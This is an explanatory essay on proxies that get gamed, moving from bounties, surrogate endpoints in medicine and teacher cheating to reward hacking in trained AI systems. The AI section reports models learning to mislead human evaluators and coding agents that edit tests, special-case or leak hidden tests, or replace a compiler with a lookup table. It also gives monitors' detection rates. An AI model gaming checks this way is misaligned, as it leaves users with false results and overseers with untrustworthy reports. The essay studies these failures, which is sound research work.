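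Faking a measure may be impossible or unprofitable even when nobody can detect the fake, and the cobra story has been challenged on both grounds. The Bombay naturalists said that cobras had never been known to breed in captivity, so farming them may not have been possible. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, argued in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow. The official paying for a dead cobra could not have told a farmed one from a wild one, but if either objection was right, nobody could have profited from farming them. Rats, by contrast, breed quickly almost anywhere, and hunting them in a sewer was so unpleasant that Hanoi's sewer workers went on strike.

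Scientists use the width of old tree rings to estimate past temperature or rainfall. A narrow ring may come from a cold summer, a drought or an insect attack, and scientists often can't tell which from the width alone. This makes the estimates uncertain, but nobody can change how wide a ring a pine grew in 1450. Someone could choose samples that favour a conclusion, which is a form of selection, or forge a piece of wood. A forester could also widen this year's ring by watering a living tree. Ring width is therefore separable for the present year but not for 1450, even though it leaves out much the same things in both.

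Conversely, nobody can counterfeit a proxy that determines the target in every situation people can reach. In those situations the target V is a function of the proxy P, written V = g(P), so anyone who reaches a score of p also produces the value g(p). If g is increasing, every action that raises the score also raises the target, and the proxy isn't separable.

The proof covers only reachable situations, and new tools can make more situations reachable. Suppose a vending machine checks a coin's weight and diameter but doesn't check its metal, design or date. If the only discs of that size and weight are real coins, the machine accepts only real coins. Once somebody learns to make blank discs of the same size and weight, the machine accepts worthless metal too, although its measurement hasn't changed.

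### Four ways a proxy can be related to its target

What happens to the target when someone changes the proxy depends on why the two were related to begin with.

| The proxy is | Proxy and target | Effect on the target of changing only the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the target | Wheat from two fields; the whole harvest | Changes by the same amount |
| A cause of the target | Vaccinations given; children protected from measles | Changes as far as the causal link allows |
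| An effect of the target | Thermometer reading; body temperature | None |
| An effect of a shared cause | Unstained fingers; healthy lungs | None |

Smoking stains the fingers and damages the lungs, so a doctor could learn something about a stranger's lungs from his fingers. But scrubbing off the stains would not improve the stranger's breathing.

In practice, people can rarely change a proxy without changing something else. If a farmer wants a larger total harvest, raising the yield of two fields does no good if he takes the fertiliser from a third. Acting on a cause of the outcome can also do harm by another route. For example, a drug may lower blood pressure but damage the kidneys.

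An effect isn't always a bad proxy. School test scores are an effect of what pupils know, but they can rise through either learning or gaming, so knowing that they normally result from learning doesn't show which of the two caused a particular rise.

Vaccinations protect children, but the vaccination rate in a government table depends on what clerks write down. A clerk who enters an inflated figure raises the reported rate without vaccinating anyone. A reported number can therefore change without the outcome changing, even when the thing it reports is a cause of that outcome.

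### Telling gaming from improvement

Computer scientists call the study of these responses strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into groups, such as loan applicants who are approved and those who are rejected. Once people know something about the rule, they can change the features it uses, such as their savings or their number of credit cards. Much early work treated all such changes as gaming. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt distinguished gaming from improvement by what the changes cause.

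Suppose a bank notices that applicants who save every month repay their loans more often. Perhaps saving gives them a reserve to fall back on. Or perhaps careful people both save and repay, and the saving itself makes no difference. The bank's records could look the same either way.

Now the bank announces that it will favour people who save. If having savings helps people repay, more customers will repay. If careful people tend both to save and to repay, careless customers will put money into a savings account before they apply and default as often as before. A method that always found rules to improve repayment would therefore have to work out which explanation is true.

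Miller and colleagues prove more generally that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. They prove a similar result for designing the cost functions used in earlier work, which specify how difficult each change is for the people who might make it.

The bank can learn more about what causes repayment by changing its rule. If it gives saving more weight for a year, and people save more but don't repay more, saving probably doesn't cause repayment. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes work that experiments indirectly in this way, and other work that uses published rules as instruments, which change a feature but affect the outcome only through that feature. These methods work only for regression, where the rule predicts a number, and not for yes-or-no decisions.

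### When a rule can reward honest effort

Even a designer who knows all the causes of an outcome may be unable to reward the right effort. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan study an evaluator who sees only a person's features and wants to encourage particular kinds of effort. If the person can improve her features by shifting effort from the desired kind to another, no rule that rewards better features will induce the desired kind.

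Suppose a teacher sees only an exam mark and a homework mark. An hour of studying adds one point to each mark. An hour of preparing a crib sheet adds c points to the exam mark only, and an hour of copying from friends adds c points to the homework mark only.

If c is 3, a pupil can replace an hour of study with 20 minutes on the crib sheet and 20 minutes of copying. She gets the same two marks and has 20 minutes left to raise both further. So if higher marks always earn a better grade, studying can't be her best choice, however the teacher combines the marks.

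If c is 1.5, faking both marks takes 80 minutes, so cheating no longer replaces studying completely. But the teacher still has to choose the weights carefully. Let w be the exam's share of the grade. The return on an hour is then

- studying: w + (1 − w) = 1
- preparing a crib sheet: 1.5w
- copying homework: 1.5(1 − w).

Studying is best when w is between one third and two thirds. If the exam counts for the whole grade, the crib sheet is better.

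When each hour adds fixed amounts, as here, the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Let aⱼ be the list of marks that an hour of activity j adds. Either some mix of activities gives at least those marks in less than an hour, or there are nonnegative weights under which no activity earns more per hour than j. This follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, because the least time needed to get at least the marks in aⱼ equals the highest weighted value of aⱼ when no activity may be worth more than 1 per hour. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that if any reasonable rule can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can.

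Two marks that a pupil can fake separately may still reward studying when the teacher combines them, because studying raises both at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result holds even for a pupil whose only reason to study is the grade, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder works willingly for a fixed wage.

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who want to pass a yes-or-no test with a reasonably high probability and may misunderstand the rule or how the features affect one another. A pupil who needs only a pass, for example, has little reason to keep working once she is confident of passing. If she doesn't know how the teacher weights the marks, she may study when copying would raise her mark more, or the reverse.

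### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

The best measurements of what happens when people change a proxy come from medicine, where the doctors and patients aren't trying to cheat. Waiting for deaths or heart attacks can make a trial very long, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They hope a treatment's effect on the surrogate will predict its effect on the outcomes patients care about.

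People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Researchers first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats it suppressed to continue with it or take a placebo.

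Echt and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs probably suppressed the harmless-looking extra beats while making lethal rhythms more likely.

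*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Two lines of algebra are enough to show that all three can be true at once.

Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The surrogate S is the proxy and the outcome Y is the target, with higher values better for both. Suppose

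S = T and Y = S − 2T.

Treatment raises S by 1. Raising S by 1 while holding T fixed raises Y by 1. But treatment also lowers Y by 2 through another route, such as a side effect, so its total effect on Y is 1 − 2 = −1.

In these equations every treated patient has the same S. An example with two patients in each group shows how ordinary data could mislead a researcher. It adds a difference between patients, U, so that S = T + U.

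| Patient | U | Surrogate S | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untreated | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Treated | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Treated | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Within each group, the patient with the higher surrogate does better. Across all four patients, the correlation between S and Y is 0.6. But on average, the treated patients' surrogate is higher by 1 and their outcome is worse by 1.

### Prentice's criteria

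The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test than correlation in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). In its usual form, it requires that

- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the treatment affects the true outcome;
- the surrogate is associated with the true outcome;
- once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

The surrogate in the table above fails the last requirement. If two patients have the same S and only one is treated, the treated patient's outcome is lower by 2, so knowing who was treated still helps predict the outcome.

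But a surrogate can pass the test without having any effect on the outcome. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, the criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose the surrogate S and the outcome Y both equal T + U, where the treatment T and the patient's constitution U each affect S and Y directly. Then Y equals S for every patient, so all four requirements hold. A second drug that raises only S would do nothing for Y, and the first drug's success would not have shown this.

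The test can also reject a surrogate that carries the whole benefit. Suppose S is an antibody that helps patients recover, and U is how ill they are. Sicker patients make more of the antibody but recover less well:

S = T + U and Y = S − 2U.

The treatment helps only by raising S. Replacing U by S − T gives Y = 2T − S, so among patients with the same antibody level, the treated ones do better by 2, because an untreated patient can reach that level only by being sicker. The last requirement therefore fails. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting the surrogate to that value.

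Researchers can avoid part of this problem by checking across trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains why they may not, even when the surrogate predicts survival well in individual patients. Suppose three drugs improve a surrogate enough to add 4, 8 and 12 months of life. If each drug also has a toxic effect that shortens life by 3 months, the net gains are 1, 5 and 9 months, and the surrogate still shows which drug is best. If the toxic effect grows with the benefit and cancels it, all three net gains are zero.

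### A drug that improved two surrogates

Torcetrapib raises HDL, often called good cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of 15,067 patients, all of whom took a statin. Half also took torcetrapib. After a year, their HDL had risen by 72 per cent and their LDL, or bad cholesterol, had fallen by 25 per cent.

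Both changes looked excellent, but 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on the statin alone. Major cardiovascular events were also 25 per cent more frequent on torcetrapib. The drug had raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These side effects may explain the harm, so the trial couldn't show whether raising HDL was useless or something else had outweighed its benefit.

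Genetics provides a separate test, because people inherit gene variants more or less at random. Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL Cholesterol and Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, studied a variant that raises HDL without much effect on other fats in the blood. Given the usual correlation between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had about 13 per cent less risk of a heart attack, but their risk was practically the same as other people's. This suggests that low HDL is partly a sign of other things that cause heart attacks, so raising it directly may do little good.

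### Surrogates that have held up

LDL has a much better record. Silverman and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Lowering LDL-C and Cardiovascular Risk Reduction Among Different Therapeutic Interventions*, combined 49 trials with about 312,000 participants. For each 1 millimole per litre reduction in LDL, statins lowered the risk of major vascular events by about 23 per cent. Other established treatments that work by helping the liver remove LDL, including diet and ezetimibe, lowered it by about 25 per cent. Getting nearly the same benefit from different treatments for the same reduction in LDL makes it more plausible that the benefit comes through LDL.

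This doesn't guarantee that a new drug will help, because torcetrapib also lowered LDL. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff et al., 2017) found that a related drug, evacetrapib, lowered LDL by about 31 per cent without reducing cardiovascular events. We should therefore be more confident in LDL as a surrogate for drugs that work in the established way than for drugs that work in a new one.

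Disease-free survival has also worked as a substitute for overall survival in colon cancer trials. It is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, and researchers can measure it sooner after surgery than overall survival. *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies* (Sargent and colleagues, 2005) compared the two across 18 trials with 20,898 patients. The correlation between a treatment's effects on the two measures was 0.92. Cancer that returned was usually fatal in those years, so delaying its return nearly always meant a longer life. If doctors became much better at treating cancer that had returned, the correlation could weaken even if disease-free survival were measured in the same way.

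### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

CAST could compare surrogate measures with deaths, which are easy to count. Schools rarely have such a clear outcome to check test scores against, so if a teacher changes her pupils' answers after the test, the scores may look the same as ones the pupils earned.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's elementary schools. They used Iowa Test results for grades three to seven, according to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. One of the two signs their method combines is an unusually large rise in a classroom's scores, followed by little progress or a decline the next year. False marks give pupils no knowledge to build on, so the gains don't carry over to the next honest test.

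The other sign is a strange pattern in the individual answers. Many pupils may share the same block of answers, or get hard questions right after missing easy ones. These patterns don't show in the total score, but someone who checks the answer sheets can use them to tell apart two classrooms with the same average.

Either sign could have an innocent cause, but finding both is much stronger evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of honest classrooms show the jump in scores, 5 per cent show odd answers, and the two signs are unrelated. Then only 2 or 3 in 1,000 would show both by chance. If 40 in 1,000 did, nearly all of those would need another explanation.

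Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher because careful cheating might go undetected. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and suggest that rules with sharp cut-offs are especially likely to encourage it. If a school can escape a penalty by moving a few pupils just above a pass mark, altering a few answers can be enough to avoid it.

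In 2002 the Chicago school system tested Jacob and Levitt's method by giving more than 100 classrooms a second, closely monitored exam. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that scores fell sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged for likely cheating. Classrooms that had made large gains on the first exam without suspicious answers kept their gains.

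## Success that is only apparent in trained AI systems

The Chicago retest could expose false scores because it measured the same skills again under conditions where teachers couldn't alter the answers. Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on the reward that developers train or test it on but fails at what the reward was meant to track. To show this, researchers likewise have to measure the target separately.

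OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed with the AI company DeepMind. People compared short video clips of an agent instead of written answers, and the algorithm selected more clips for comparison where it was least certain. The method suits tasks that are easier to recognise than to define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

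The simulated robot hand that Lang and Forré mention comes from the same work. It learned to move between the object and the camera instead of grasping the object. The proxy was a person's choice between two videos, and in a flat image a hand in front of an object can look like a hand grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The lines gave evaluators information that more choices between the old videos would not have given them, but somebody first had to notice the problem. OpenAI gave no figures for how often it occurred.

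### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF could have a similar effect on people who judge arguments and computer programs. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

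For the reading task, they trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because they had found in a pilot study that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

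Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
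| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the models' training as before it. They used the full three minutes for the reading answers both times, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The models had become better at supporting wrong answers, for instance with invented statistics. Their faulty programs had also become harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs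 often passed. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its faults were easier to see.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself, the models answered correctly more often, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. So the models could learn to do better, and the imperfect reward was probably the problem.

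The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. The programming reward also imitated the evaluators' habits, so it isn't surprising that the programs passed the evaluators' tests. The result with the general reward model is more worrying, because that kind of feedback is common and nobody designed it to produce this effect. The models need not have intended to mislead anyone. An evaluator with three minutes sees only part of what matters, which is the situation Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically.

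Wen and colleagues also tried using a model's internal activity to detect faulty programs. This method had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had trained to sabotage its work, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. It may therefore detect deception that researchers trained in deliberately but miss deception that ordinary training produces.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

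In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a much cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. They then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions kept out of training. They instructed the model to end each response with a line giving its answer.

During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 50.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 7.2 per cent. Most of this fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with an answer line dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. Of the roughly 35 remaining answers, 65.7 per cent were right, compared with 55.6 per cent before training, but 35 answers are too few to show that the model had improved. On a separate set of 84 questions that Sahoo and Shenk used to follow the training, only five answers remained,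 and one was right.

The length limit may have cut off many answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had to put its answer last, but the reward kept rising for responses beyond that limit. By the end of training, responses were filling the whole limit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this explanation from a learned preference for not committing to an answer, and that a test with a higher limit would settle the question.

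They also claim to prove that not answering is the optimal response to such a reward. Without the length limit, their argument shows only that not answering does not lower the reward, because a long legal opinion that ends with an answer gets the same reward.

The study's "true reward" is also an incomplete measure. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50 per cent of the answers were right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2 per cent were right and 3.7 per cent wrong, for an average of 0.035. The average changed little, although the model went from guessing to mostly not answering. A client might not care about the difference, but a developer who watched only the true reward would have missed a drastic change in behaviour.

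The trained model also cited more cases. A program extracted 12 case names from its responses to the 84 questions, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed an automatic check of their form, but that check can't show whether a case exists. Sahoo and Shenk did one run with one model, and they deliberately chose a reward that ignored correctness. Their study shows how such a reward can fail, but not how often the rewards developers use fail this way.

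### Coding agents that pass the tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and revise its work. Developers often judge its code by unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the expected output. Passing these tests is a proxy for the target, which is software that does what its specification describes.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks on which the ideal score is zero. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, if a function should find two suitable numbers in a range, the altered test might require three. In another version, they added a second test that required a different output for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification, but an agent could pass only by violating it.

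On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76 per cent of the tasks with one altered value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests, against instructions. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected output, or that counted how many times the test had called it so that it could give different outputs for the same input. A few returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

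The check is unusually clear-cut because nobody has to judge whether a pass was honest. Zhong and colleagues also removed any altered SWE-bench task that the original repair could still pass. But the rates can't be applied to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Language models acting as monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks.

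*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 tasks that can be solved honestly, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, and their work is then checked with hidden tests that combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would require both in one query.

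Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests were much lower, by 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up those results. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A separate search program, which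 decided which attempts to keep, chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Such exploits were rare. More often, each part of the program worked but the parts couldn't share information. For this reason, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count every gap between the two scores as reward hacking, though they acknowledge that this kind wasn't deliberate. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake. The gap is therefore a good measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, but not of how often agents exploit the tests.

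### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between defining a concept and using it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real places.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in only a few, fairly predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person would answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it may still get a perfect score, and the exam is then not a valid test of the model's understanding.

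"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly were then asked to recognise examples of it, produce new ones and edit existing ones. They failed at 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. The published failure rate for recognition is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

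Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of the concept, then asked it separately which of the two it had produced. If the model's idea was mistaken but consistent, its answer should match what it had been asked to produce. On average, the two conflicted about 11 per cent of the time. The figure was about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and between 1 and 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

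The study's weakest part is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as judging whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, look hard for anyone. The models are also old now. Nobody had trained them to maximise the number of correct definitions, so the study is better evidence of a test that doesn't transfer from people to machines than of reward hacking.

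### Tests that reject correct work

Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed software repairs, to compare coding models after its release in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason for dropping it. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or solutions have got into a model's training data, so the model may reproduce an answer from that data instead of solving the problem. A benchmark can also err in the other direction, by failing good work.

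OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. According to a summary on the website Useful Machines, 59.4 per cent of these had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected programs that worked. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score had slowly risen to 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark may have had very little left to measure.

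Faulty tests and contamination can make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a function to have a particular name that the task description never mentions. A model that writes a working function will probably fail, but one that remembers the original repair will pass. Training a model on such tests would reward memory and penalise correct work.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading as tests of a model because they come from real software projects. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the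 benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A total score can hide both errors when they cancel out. A benchmark that wrongly rejects ten correct repairs and wrongly accepts ten copied ones gives the same total as one that judges all twenty correctly.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the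 expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

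METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy, since it can fall either because a model cheats less or because it hides its cheating better. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

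### Inability, unclear instructions or pursuit of the score

A model may score high without reaching the target because it can't do the task, because the instructions are unclear, or because it pursues the score. These causes could all produce the same gap between the score and the target, so researchers have to change something and see whether the gap changes.

No honest solution exists in ImpossibleBench, so a model's inability to find one can't explain a pass. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 92 to 1 per cent by telling it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest instructions had told models to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible if the two conflict, so some of the passes under those instructions are hard to call cheating. But another OpenAI model, o3, still passed 33 per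 cent of the puzzles under the strictest instructions.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by reporting that it needed human attention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. These two models may therefore have cheated in many cases because they had no acceptable way to give up. The option made much less difference to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for the models tested, but it also made them worse at ordinary tasks.

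In SpecBench, inability is a serious possibility. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 to 9 points. The agents apparently could make the features work together but had lacked feedback on whether they did. On the compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points, perhaps because the agents couldn't satisfy all the tests at once. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

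The two benchmarks also seem to give conflicting results on whether the problem grows with capability. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. Both results make sense if it takes skill to get round an impossible test and also to build a program whose parts work together. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking grows more serious as models become more capable, because stronger models search harder for behaviour that a simplified reward can't distinguish from good work. This may be true of deliberate exploits, but the SpecBench results show that it isn't true of every gap between a score and its target.

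Removing a shortcut can show whether a model needed it. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of its successful repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If these second-hand figures are right, copied fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points when they were blocked. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, unless it remembered the fixes from its training. Using a shortcut is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the work.

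What an agent writes can be more informative than its score. A failed attempt at a compiler would be unlikely to produce a table of another compiler's outputs for the visible tests. The agent wrote the table, but the search program, which compared only scores, kept it. Training can also favour exploits without anyone intending it. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, by Thaman, in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

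*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a known shortcut in each of 89 coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. The researchers collected 2,225 records of agents at work and varied how much the instructions revealed about the shortcut. If an agent still uses the shortcut after the instructions have described it as a flaw in the task, misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

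## What ties a measure to the thing it measures

A measure that leaves a great deal out can still work if counterfeits are expensive, physically impossible or risky.

### Signals that cost some people more than others

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how the difficulty of sending a signal can make it believable. For example, an employer might pay 10 to a worker he believes is able and 4 to anyone else. He can't see ability, but he can see how closely an application fits the job, on a scale starting at 0. Each point on the scale takes time and trouble equivalent to losing 1 in pay for an able worker and 3 for a less able one.

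If the employer pays 10 for any application that reaches s points, reaching s is worth 6 more than accepting 4. An able worker will do it if s is below 6, and a less able worker won't if 3s is above 6, which means s is above 2. Any standard between 2 and 6 therefore separates the two. At a standard of 3, an able worker ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, while a less able one would get 10 − 9 = 1, so he does better to accept 4. He is free to write a careful application, and the standard separates the two workers even if writing one makes nobody better at the job.

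The requirement that one more unit of the signal always costs the better type less is called the single-crossing condition. (On a graph of signal against pay, a curve joining combinations that one type likes equally well crosses the other type's curve only once.)

Suppose a writing tool cuts both workers' costs to a tenth, to 0.1 a point for the more able worker and 0.3 for the less able one. Single crossing still holds, and a standard between 20 and 60 points would separate them. But an application can fit a job only so well. If the scale stops at 10, the less able worker can reach the top at a cost of 3 and gain 6, so both workers do, and the score no longer separates them.

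Something like this seems to have happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for one-off jobs. Galdin and Silbert studied its coding jobs in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using a language model to rate how well each proposal fitted the job and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that fitted better by one standard deviation helped a worker as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-fitting proposals took more effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for a good fit dropped sharply, and fit no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the website's own AI tool, the better-fitting ones had taken less effort.

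Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated the market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the top fifth of workers by ability 19 per cent less often and the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers were very slightly better off, because wages fell. The model estimates ability from workers' effort and bids, so these figures depend on how well Spence's theory describes the market.

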